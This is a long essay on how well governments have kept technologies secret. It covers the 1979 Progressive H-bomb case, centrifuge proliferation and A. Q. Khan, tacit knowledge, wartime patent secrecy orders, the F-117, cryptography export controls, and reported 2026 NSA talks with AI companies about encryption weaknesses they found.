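In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the publication of an article that pieced together the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with a degree in economics, had researched it by reading public literature, interviewing scientists and officials, and touring weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the article to show that nuclear secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate on weapons.

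The government argued that even if the pieces of Morland's article were public, nobody had published them in that combination before, and the combination was Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since only a country with large resources could build a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized nation avoid approaches that don't work and develop one faster. Soviet scientists later admitted that stolen intelligence had helped them in a similar way.

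The suit confirmed that Morland's article contained something real, a risk that had made the Atomic Energy Commission reluctant to comment on outsiders' work. Other people went looking, and a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them after declassifying them by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much of the same idea. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article appeared in the November issue.

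Five governments had already tested hydrogen bombs, so they learned nothing from Morland's article. Morland also did not show that an amateur could design one, since understanding the principle of a weapon is far from enough to produce a working design. The case shows that a court order can do little once the remaining clues are scattered through libraries and conversations.

### Centrifuges built at home and centrifuges bought from Khan

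A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, and the American government tried from early on to control the equipment for making it as well as the knowledge. In 1954 American occupation authorities in West Germany stopped Brazil from buying gas centrifuges from a German firm, according to the National Security Archive. Officials did not expect such controls to last indefinitely. By about 1960 a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission had concluded, in a report that the National Security Archive (2012) later published, that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build.

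*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that almost any state can now make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled parts. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the State Department, examined the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries and interviewed programme directors from nearly a dozen. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries in his study built such a centrifuge with "a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count from the same study, saying that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help.

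Kemp argues that the machine stayed the same while ordinary industry caught up with it. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. In his view, the remaining difficulty is running a research programme, which defeated Libya and possibly Iraq.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a supplier to Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had founded. He took centrifuge plans home to Pakistan, built a network of foreign suppliers, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) credits him with "greatly advanc[ing]" the programme of Pakistan, which had almost no industry of its own.

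Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's transfers slowed proliferation. The plans he stole were for a centrifuge that Urenco had abandoned. They were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue this one. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took an average of two. Iran and Libya received the same difficult machine, and Khan himself said they lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how to use it.

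Khan's network was also easier to watch than separate programmes would have been, because its customers needed the same parts. British and American intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they followed a cargo from the factory and had the ship carrying it to Libya intercepted. Knowledge of the shared design later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant.

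The comparison of six years with two is weaker evidence against the value of Khan's plans than it seems, because Pakistan's machine was more complicated than the ones other countries built for themselves, and countries that buy help tend to be those that would struggle without it. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, states that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not have made centrifuges on their own. If so, a country that took six years with Khan's plans might have taken ten without them. Montgomery's argument is stronger for North Korea. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that test forward, though they probably helped the country enlarge its stockpile afterwards.

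### Skills that documents do not carry

The Soviet copyists, the British veterans and Khan's customers all had drawings or direct experience to start from, and all struggled. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, attribute much of this difficulty to tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected bomb design to be simple once they had the fissile material. One future Nobel laureate advised Edward Teller not to bother going to Los Alamos because the task would be too easy. The physicists had underestimated the many engineering problems involved.

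Published science can be just as hard to copy. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley wrote many papers about it, but laboratories elsewhere often could not build one until they hired somebody from Berkeley.

When Livermore opened in 1952, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two bombs fizzled. One explosion failed even to knock over the tower that held the device. But these designers had deliberately tried new materials and techniques, while Dobson and Selden, working there a decade later with far less information, aimed only at a weapon like those of 1945. Tacit knowledge may matter less for a first crude bomb than for an advanced one, though the comparison is imperfect because nobody built Dobson and Selden's design.

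Training advanced weapons designers is slow. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers. They simulated explosions on computers, but used 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests to check whether the programs were right.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nuclear weapons designers stopped working and died without training successors, their skills would die with them, and in that limited sense the world would have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. Textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops this idea into a plan for making disarmament last, which includes the erosion of tacit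 knowledge.

The argument has limits. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Machines can also replace skills. Dennis describes how copying DNA in a test tube once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, whereas researchers now buy a machine to do it. Kemp's centrifuge builders benefited from a similar change in manufacturing tools. Later generations might therefore find reinventing a technology easier than inventing it was, especially since they would know from the start that it was possible.

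### Documents, people and materials

If practical skill is the main obstacle, a stolen blueprint is worth much less than an engineer who can explain it. Frank made this point when he introduced the Nth Country briefings. He thought most technical people would find the understanding needed to use a document much harder to transfer than the document itself, though many people had believed after the war that a few pieces of paper could carry the secret of the bomb abroad. On this view, governments should worry less about documents and more about where experienced people go, as companies do when rivals hire their staff. Dennis notes that the United States ran programmes to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills, but that Iran still appears to have hired one.

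The argument for still keeping documents secret is that they help people avoid wasted effort, as even the Soviet scientists admitted. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation, yet it still thinks design information deserves special protection. That protection seems reasonable for a good design but is harder to justify for the basic physics, which three beginners could assemble from a library.

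Controlling people and materials will not work permanently either. Kemp wants governments to concentrate on why states seek nuclear weapons, because technology controls will eventually fail. He would still keep some controls, since they make advanced centrifuges harder to obtain and further hinder badly organised programmes. Most countries that developed centrifuges never built a bomb, which suggests that something other than a lack of ability stopped them.

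### How much time secrecy bought

Keeping a design secret delays a weapon only if design is the slowest part of the work. Suppose a government needs five years to build reactors and produce plutonium, and three years to design a bomb. It can do both at once, so the design adds nothing to the total time. If secrecy doubled the design time to six years, the bomb would arrive one year later, not three. This may be why estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union are modest. By those estimates, keeping the design from Soviet spies would have extended the four-year American monopoly by six months to two years.

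Secrecy about a crude bomb design would probably delay a government with similar talent by at most about the three years the Nth Country physicists took, and the government could make plutonium during that time. The *Progressive* injunction delayed one article by about six months. Before that, secrecy had kept the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb from the public for about 28 years, but the Soviet Union tested such a weapon only three years after the United States.

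Centrifuge controls lasted longer because they covered equipment as well as information. If Kemp's dates are right, the controls were a serious obstacle for one or two decades after engineers developed the basic machine. By his estimates, a country working alone might now need about two years to develop a simple centrifuge, and longer to build a plant and enrich enough uranium for a weapon.

Dennis calls missing know-how a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and thinks the delay gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. They sometimes do, as with Libya, which had bought Khan's equipment but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003.

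## Why commercial research is hard to keep secret

Governments did not have to advertise the atomic bombs they built, but a company must persuade outsiders to buy its product, invest in the business, work there and let it construct buildings. These people all want to know something about the company's work first, so it can keep only parts of that work secret and has to choose which ones.

### How information leaves a company

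Anyone who buys a product can take it apart. In late August 2023 Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that the United States had tried to cut off from advanced chips, began selling a phone without saying who had made its main processor. Within about a week TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles electronics, had examined the chip. It concluded that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, had made the chip with a more advanced process than American officials had meant their export controls to allow. TechInsights could not tell from the chip what share of SMIC's chips were usable, which determines how many the company could make and at what cost.

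Companies that run software on their own computers and sell only the results give buyers less to examine. But buyers can still measure what the software does, and rivals then know what is possible.

An American patent must describe an invention in enough detail for a person of ordinary skill in the field to make and use it, according to Nestor (2026) in the law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. In return, the inventor gets a temporary monopoly. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, sometimes before the product is on sale. But legal scholars cited by Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, point out that patent attorneys have an incentive to draft broad claims that disclose as little as possible. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) may therefore overstate how much filings reveal when it argues that they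 have become the world's largest open-source intelligence database. A series of filings is probably more useful for learning what a company is working on than for copying its work.

Scientific papers get out because researchers build their careers on publications, as Joliot did in 1939. A company that forbids its researchers to publish will therefore find it harder to hire good researchers.

Engineers who change jobs take their tacit knowledge with them, and California, home to much of the American computer industry, voids most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. They may also take documents. In 2017 Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent as Google, sued Uber, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up, which Uber then bought. Part of Waymo's evidence was a drawing of Uber's circuit board, which a supplier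 had accidentally emailed to Waymo. The companies settled in 2018, so no court decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets.

Suppliers have to know what a customer needs before they can make it, and they often serve several competitors at once. Large customers also want information early. For example, a phone company that plans to use a new chip must design the phone around it long before the chip goes on sale.

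Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to publish accounts and describe the main risks to their business. They must also report when a single customer provides a tenth or more of their revenue, although accounting rules let them omit the customer's name. Competitors can tell from a sudden rise in capital spending that a company is building something large, but they often can't tell what it is for.

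A company building a new factory or data centre usually needs permission from the local planning authority, a grid connection and permits for backup generators, and many of these applications are public. Developers sometimes apply through a subsidiary with an uninformative name and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. This can hide the client's identity for a while, but neighbours still find out about the building.

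### From spin-off to spin-on

For the first decades of the Cold War, the American government had a lot of control over advanced technology because it paid for the development. The American Prospect describes the usual model, called "spin-off", in which developers built a technology for the military first, and commercial uses came later. Officials could keep a technology secret for as long as they needed and then release it to industry.

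In *Beyond Spinoff*, Branscomb, Carter and colleagues (1992) called for a reappraisal of this relationship. They doubted that spin-off had ever been a good way to build commercial technology. According to the bookseller Menrva Books' description of the book, they considered it at best "a weak and expensive substitute" for supporting commercial technology directly. By the early 1990s, commercial firms were ahead of the defence industry in several fields that mattered to the armed forces, including software and semiconductors. The military increasingly adapted civilian technology, a process sometimes called "spin-on". William Perry, Defense Secretary from 1994 to 1997, believed that most of the technologies his department depended on had commercial equivalents. He concluded, in a statement quoted by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, that the department did not need to maintain its own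 capability in those areas.

Research funding has also shifted from government to business. American research and development cost an estimated $792 billion in 2024, in 2017 dollars, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* by NCSES, the statistics centre of the National Science Foundation (NSF). Business paid for $592 billion of this, or about 75%, and the federal government for $148 billion, or about 19%. NCSES also reports that federal funding fell from a peak of 1.86% of national output in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024. Business overtook the government as a source of funds in the 1980s, according to NSF's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates the U.S. R&D enterprise*.

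The government has also lost influence inside companies. In 1964 it paid for about $45 billion of research by American businesses, in 2017 dollars. By 2024 that had dropped to $28 billion, less than a twentieth of what businesses spent on research themselves. These totals cover everything from medicines to cars, so they are a poor guide to any single field, such as nuclear warheads, where governments are still the only customers.

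### What a state loses by closing a field

A government that closes a commercial field has to replace the money customers were paying. Suppose a new chip costs $10 billion to develop. If an army buys 100,000 of them and nobody else is allowed to buy any, development adds $100,000 to the cost of each chip. If the public buys another 100 million, development adds only about $100 per chip. Sales of each generation of a commercial chip also help to pay for the next. Without those sales, the army could pay the higher price for a few special parts, but it would struggle to do so for every generation of chips.

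The government would also lose researchers. Some would accept the restrictions, as Manhattan Project physicists did in wartime, but others would move to an open field or another country. The remaining groups would work more slowly if they could not compare results.

If one country restricted its companies' research, foreign companies would carry on with theirs. During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush reported that his research contractors were uneasy about secrecy because foreign companies might reach the world market first. Something similar later happened with centrifuges, which three European countries kept developing after American companies stopped.

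### Eleven thousand secret inventions

The best evidence on the drawbacks of secrecy comes from a wartime programme that made thousands of private inventions secret. On 1 July 1940 Congress authorised the US Patent Office to withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". Patent examiners sent sensitive applications to reviewers from four military and civilian agencies, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who broke an order could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

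Gross, an economist at Duke University, puts the total at about 11,200 secrecy orders, or roughly one for every 25 wartime patent applications. The orders fell most heavily on fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, most of which had commercial as well as military value. At the height of the war, they covered more than half of the applications in the most affected fields. On 30 November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders. Fewer than 800 were left by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

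Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications from archives, leaving out those of the Manhattan Project. For each firm, he calculated the share of its wartime applications that officials had made secret, and compared its patenting before and after the war. Firms with a high share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small firms and from those without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it is more likely that they stopped inventing, because he would expect a switch to trade secrets to be more common among large firms.

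The effect of secrecy on other inventors was harder to measure, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. On average, secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as open patents of the same type and year. But most of the secrecy orders ended together, so an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference, comparing each group with open patents from the same field and year. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one citation than those from 1940. The gap appeared in citations from inventions made three or four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions, but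 that later inventors did not forget the original ideas.

Citation records begin only in 1947, so Gross checked this result by tracing new technical words from patent titles. Words from inventions kept secret longer again appeared less often in later patents, although the sample was much smaller.

He also looked for an effect on sales, using product catalogues from Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the company with the most secrecy orders. About 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in its catalogues. Almost no terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference. The evidence covers one company in one industry, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job. Still, it is consistent with the orders hindering sales by preventing inventors from showing their products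 to customers.

The orders do seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Before 1945, new words from secret patents appeared in patents and books no more often than other new words, and then their use jumped. Gross found no such jump in books for words from applications that officials had reviewed but left open. Other wartime controls ended at about the same time, so the orders may be only part of the reason. Spying also would not show up in a count of printed words.

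Contractors with the wartime research office fared better than other firms, and Gross found that secrecy orders had no effect on later citations of their inventions. Some contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, and all had a government customer regardless of their civilian sales. For a firm without such a customer, a secrecy order could eliminate the entire return on an invention. This suggests that a state can close a field at a tolerable cost to its developers if it is willing to pay them. Paying them was easier when the government funded most of the research.

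### Secrecy orders today

Congress made the system permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. In peacetime, orders now last one year, but the government can keep renewing them. Inventors can appeal. Two cryptographic patent applications from the Second World War stayed secret until 2000.

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to Patent Office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The most recent count, for fiscal 2025, is 6,543, from *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* gives the same total and reports 102 new orders and 30 removals that year, which matches the increase from the official 2024 figure. New orders had risen from 45 in 2020 to 356 in 2024 before falling sharply in 2025.

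Few of these orders affect purely commercial research. Most apply to inventions by government employees or contractors. The Patent Office imposed none on private inventors in 2024 and, according to the video, 18 in 2025. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued about one order for every 5,000 applications, compared with one in 25 during the war. Some orders are also fairly mild. The least severe kind, which made up 145 of the 356 new orders in 2024, forbids export but allows other disclosure for legitimate business purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

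A secrecy order can also come after an invention is already public. American law lets inventors publish an invention and still apply for a patent within a year. Nestor argues that changes to the law in 2013 made early disclosure more common and secrecy orders less effective. Private inventors get little warning that they should keep an invention secret, because the list of sensitive subjects is classified. The latest edition the public can read, from 1971, includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons.

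In 2012 the Patent Office asked whether it should extend secrecy to inventions that mattered to the country's "economic security". Companies and patent lawyers objected, arguing in part that firms would be unable to sell any invention that a buyer could easily observe or reverse-engineer. Officials who discussed keeping the wartime system in peacetime in August 1945 had a similar worry, that it would drive invention underground.

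### Secrets that companies keep

Companies keep many secrets voluntarily, and chipmaking shows how well this can work. A competitor can see the layers of a finished chip under a microscope, but not the temperatures, gases and timings used to make them. A modern process has hundreds of steps, and a factory may spend months adjusting them before most of its chips work. The staff who make these adjustments gain much tacit knowledge that a rival would lack.

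Companies often have good reason to patent a new type of product but keep the manufacturing process secret. Patenting the process would publish the method, and the owner would have trouble proving that a competitor was using it in its own factory. Competitors will see the product anyway, and the owner can buy theirs to check for copying.

Chipmakers still reveal a lot about their manufacturing processes. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and Nvidia, announces new generations of its process years in advance, along with the improvements in speed and power it expects. It also gives chip designers the rules their designs must follow. TSMC has to share this information to win orders, and it can do so without revealing how to reproduce the process.

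### Stealth aircraft

The F-117 seems to show that a state can keep a whole technology secret within an open industry. Lockheed was a publicly traded company with competitors, suppliers and engineers who might change employers, yet the aircraft flew for more than seven years before the Air Force admitted it existed.

Part of the theory had been public for much longer. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had worked out how to calculate the way radar waves scatter from an object's edges. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* reports that Lockheed found the idea in a "long, dense technical paper" published in Moscow. Ben Rich, who ran the company's secret development laboratory, dated the paper to 1966, while MiGFlug's *The Soviet Scientist Who Accidentally Gave America Stealth* says 1962. Rich called the analysis "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology",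 according to the National Security Archive.

The Soviet Union had published the theory without recognizing its value. Lockheed still had to turn it into a computer program, and then into a working aircraft. The computers of the time could handle only flat surfaces, which is why the F-117 looks like a cut gemstone. A clear photograph would have revealed something about how the aircraft worked. EurAsian Times (2026) notes that the Air Force flew it only at night so that nobody could photograph it.

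The F-117 stayed secret largely because stealth had almost no commercial use. Airlines want air traffic controllers to see their aircraft. Lockheed had one customer, which paid for the development, vetted the staff and wanted the aircraft kept secret. In this respect the F-117 was more like a nuclear warhead than a computer chip, so its history is weak evidence that a government could hide a technology that millions of people wanted to buy.

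Even so, the general idea became public well before the design did. In August 1980, after press leaks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the United States was working on aircraft that radar could not easily detect, eight years before it released the first official photograph of the F-117. Outsiders usually learn of a commercial technology's existence and purpose much sooner, because the developer wants buyers and investors to know. The exact details can stay secret for far longer, especially when they lie in a manufacturing process that nobody outside the factory can see. A government watching a commercial field can therefore expect to find out who is working on what, but it may have little idea how close they are to making it work.

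## Cryptography, a state monopoly that became a commercial field

Until the 1970s, serious research on codes was almost as much a government business as nuclear weapons were. Armies and diplomats were the main users, and the agencies that protected their messages also tried to read everyone else's. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) did this work, and in Britain it was done by GCHQ, the successor to the wartime codebreakers. But cryptography, unlike nuclear weapons, needs no uranium and leaves almost no physical trace. Once banks and computer companies wanted it too, the NSA had little to control except what people published and sold, and it spent more than twenty years trying to control both.

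### What public-key cryptography does

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret number. In older systems, the sender and receiver needed the same key and had to share it safely in advance. An army can send keys by courier, at some expense. But a thousand people who all want to write to each other privately would need 499,500 separate keys, one for each pair. An online shop cannot meet each customer beforehand to exchange a key.

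Public-key cryptography gives each person two related keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. The method relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. For instance, multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but working out which two primes produced a very large number is hard.

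In a toy example, the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with another number, 3. To send the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver's private number is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, and 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Finding the 7 requires knowing the two primes. Anyone can factor 33 to get them, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

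Nobody has proved that splitting such numbers has to be hard. Mathematicians have long tried to find a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer and have not published one. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) calls the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption "shaky". That is a strong word for assumptions that have survived fifty years of attention, but they remain unproven.

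### One discovery, made twice

James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, began thinking in 1969 about the cost of distributing keys to the British armed forces. He had come across an anonymous wartime report from the Bell telephone company about protecting a call by having the receiver add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. This gave him the idea that if the receiver took part in the scrambling, the two sides might not need to share a secret first. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a classified paper showing that this was possible in principle, but he could not find a calculation that would do it.

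Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. He was 22, had joined GCHQ that September, and worked it out in an evening after a colleague described the problem. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, another young mathematician there, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others are listening to. GCHQ told the NSA but made little use of this work because the computers of the time were too slow.

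Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were working on the problem at Stanford University, partly because Diffie expected ordinary people to communicate over computer networks and want privacy. In November 1976 they published the idea of public keys and a key-agreement method equivalent to Williamson's. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had independently reached a related idea. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same system as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. *Scientific American* described it that August and told readers they could get the technical paper by sending a stamped envelope, which thousands did.

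GCHQ did not disclose its work on public-key cryptography until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Simon Singh's history *The Code Book* (1999) recounts that Williamson had wanted to reveal the work to block the American patents, but senior managers overruled him. Soviet officials had likewise stayed silent and let Gernot Zippe patent their centrifuge.

GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but for most of that time it was hiding only the fact that it had been first. It was nearly seven years ahead of public researchers on Ellis's idea and about three and a half years ahead on RSA.

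### Warnings, secrecy orders and voluntary review

At first the NSA had some success in influencing companies. In the early 1970s IBM developed a cipher for Lloyds Bank's cash machines, and a later version became the American government's standard for unclassified data in 1977. The NSA advised on the design and persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key than its engineers had planned. In 1974 IBM's researchers also discovered a powerful general technique for analysing ciphers, which the company kept secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until 1990, sixteen years later, so mathematical discoveries do not always become public quickly.

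University researchers were harder to control. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing cryptographic papers might break the law on arms exports. That law treated encryption as a munition, and presenting work at a conference attended by foreigners could count as exporting it. The NSA denied having prompted the letter. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for some months while its lawyers considered the issue. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work himself because Stanford's lawyers had said the university might not be able to defend the students. Nobody was prosecuted, and MIT mailed the copies in December. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to require approval for publishing such research would violate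 the constitutional protection of free speech.

The agency also tried invention secrecy orders. In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed one on George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and another on a group of inventors in Seattle who had built a cheap voice scrambler. Both told the press. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and the other by October. Bobby Inman, who then ran the NSA, called the first a bureaucratic mistake but defended the second as a well-meant attempt to preserve government control of cryptography. Davida had a university post and the Seattle group had a consumer product, so they had more to gain by complaining than by keeping quiet.

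Inman then tried persuasion. A committee of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the system did not restrict those who declined or those abroad. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Merkle, who by then worked there. Xerox complied, but someone who had received a copy passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who put it on the internet.

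### Export controls and the Clipper chip

By the 1990s the research was in textbooks, and the NSA was mostly trying to limit products. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed a licence to export it. Under a 1992 arrangement, they could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 40-bit keys were far weaker than the 128-bit keys in the domestic version of Netscape's web browser.

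The export controls also weakened products sold inside the country, because some companies disliked maintaining two versions and shipped the weak one to everybody. But the government could not keep strong software from leaving the country. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it was soon in use overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's full source code as a book.

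In April 1993 the White House tried to give customers strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. The Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones, scrambled calls with a secret algorithm. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and give their halves to investigators who had legal authority. Civil liberties groups objected, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the access feature. Foreign companies also had no reason to buy a telephone that the American government could tap, and Americans could already get encryption without government access. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip, and the administration had dropped it by 1996.

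Export controls lasted a little longer. A committee of the National Research Council recommended relaxing them in 1996, and most of its members had seen the classified arguments for keeping them. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies could reasonably say that the rules now mainly helped their foreign competitors. In January 2000 the government allowed the export of retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

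Courts also played a part. Daniel Bernstein, who began his case as a graduate student at Berkeley, won rulings that source code was protected speech. But the Justice Department had given similar advice about research in 1978, and the controls on products lasted more than twenty years after that. They gave way when online shopping made encryption something every software company needed to sell, so commercial demand probably mattered more than the lawsuits.

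### The findings of 2026

The NSA next attempted restraint over encryption weaknesses that AI had helped to find. On 2 December 2026 it announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption people now rely on. It told the operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the call to move faster.

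Officials did not name the affected systems. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST had published a single statement without technical details, and that academic cryptographers were mostly silent. He understood that the people who knew more were sworn to secrecy. Outsiders also confused the private findings with Anthropic's research on a different branch of cryptography, published on 30 November.

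Three days after the official warning, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that the findings were theirs and had nothing to do with the published papers. They said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but did not mention a pause.

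Accounts of what happened before December come mainly from unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. By this account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, which goes further than anything they have said publicly.

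The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request but could not tell whether every company had complied. Two sources told Reuters that all three companies had, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November (Reuters, in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The same sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

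On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial and the reports may conflict less than they seem to, because an agency could truthfully deny slowing AI in general while having asked for a halt in one narrow field. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming some government control when he said, in a podcast released on 6 December, that the government was right to claim the decision about who sees such work and when. His statement supports the government's authority over the research but does not confirm a pause. The press accounts agree on the main point, but they may share sources.

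### Careful disclosure or slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about publishing weaknesses, but argues that this is different from slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cipher because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed. If legitimate researchers stop trying, an adversary may still find a weakness, and the defenders will learn of it later. Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

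American physicists followed a similar policy in 1940, when they continued fission research but withheld the sensitive papers. It worked partly because there were few physicists involved. Continued research also gives spies more to steal, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal new findings. The risk of theft is the best reason for a pause, because a result that nobody has found cannot leak. But this reason is good only if an adversary is more likely to steal a result than to discover it independently, and nobody outside the companies and agencies has the evidence to judge that.

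Silence about a weakness also does harm. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. If a system's owners do not know that they should replace it, its messages keep adding to that collection. GCHQ's silence in the 1970s was different because it withheld a useful tool rather than leaving people to rely on a faulty one.

### How the two episodes compare

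Far fewer organisations seem to have been involved in 2026 than in the fight over public-key cryptography, when the NSA was trying to influence universities, software companies, hobbyists and foreign manufacturers, most of whom had no obligation to it. The 2026 reports name three companies, all American and already in close contact with the government. The government can much more easily make a request of three companies and check that they comply. IBM kept silent for sixteen years, which suggests that a company may also honour such a request for a long time.

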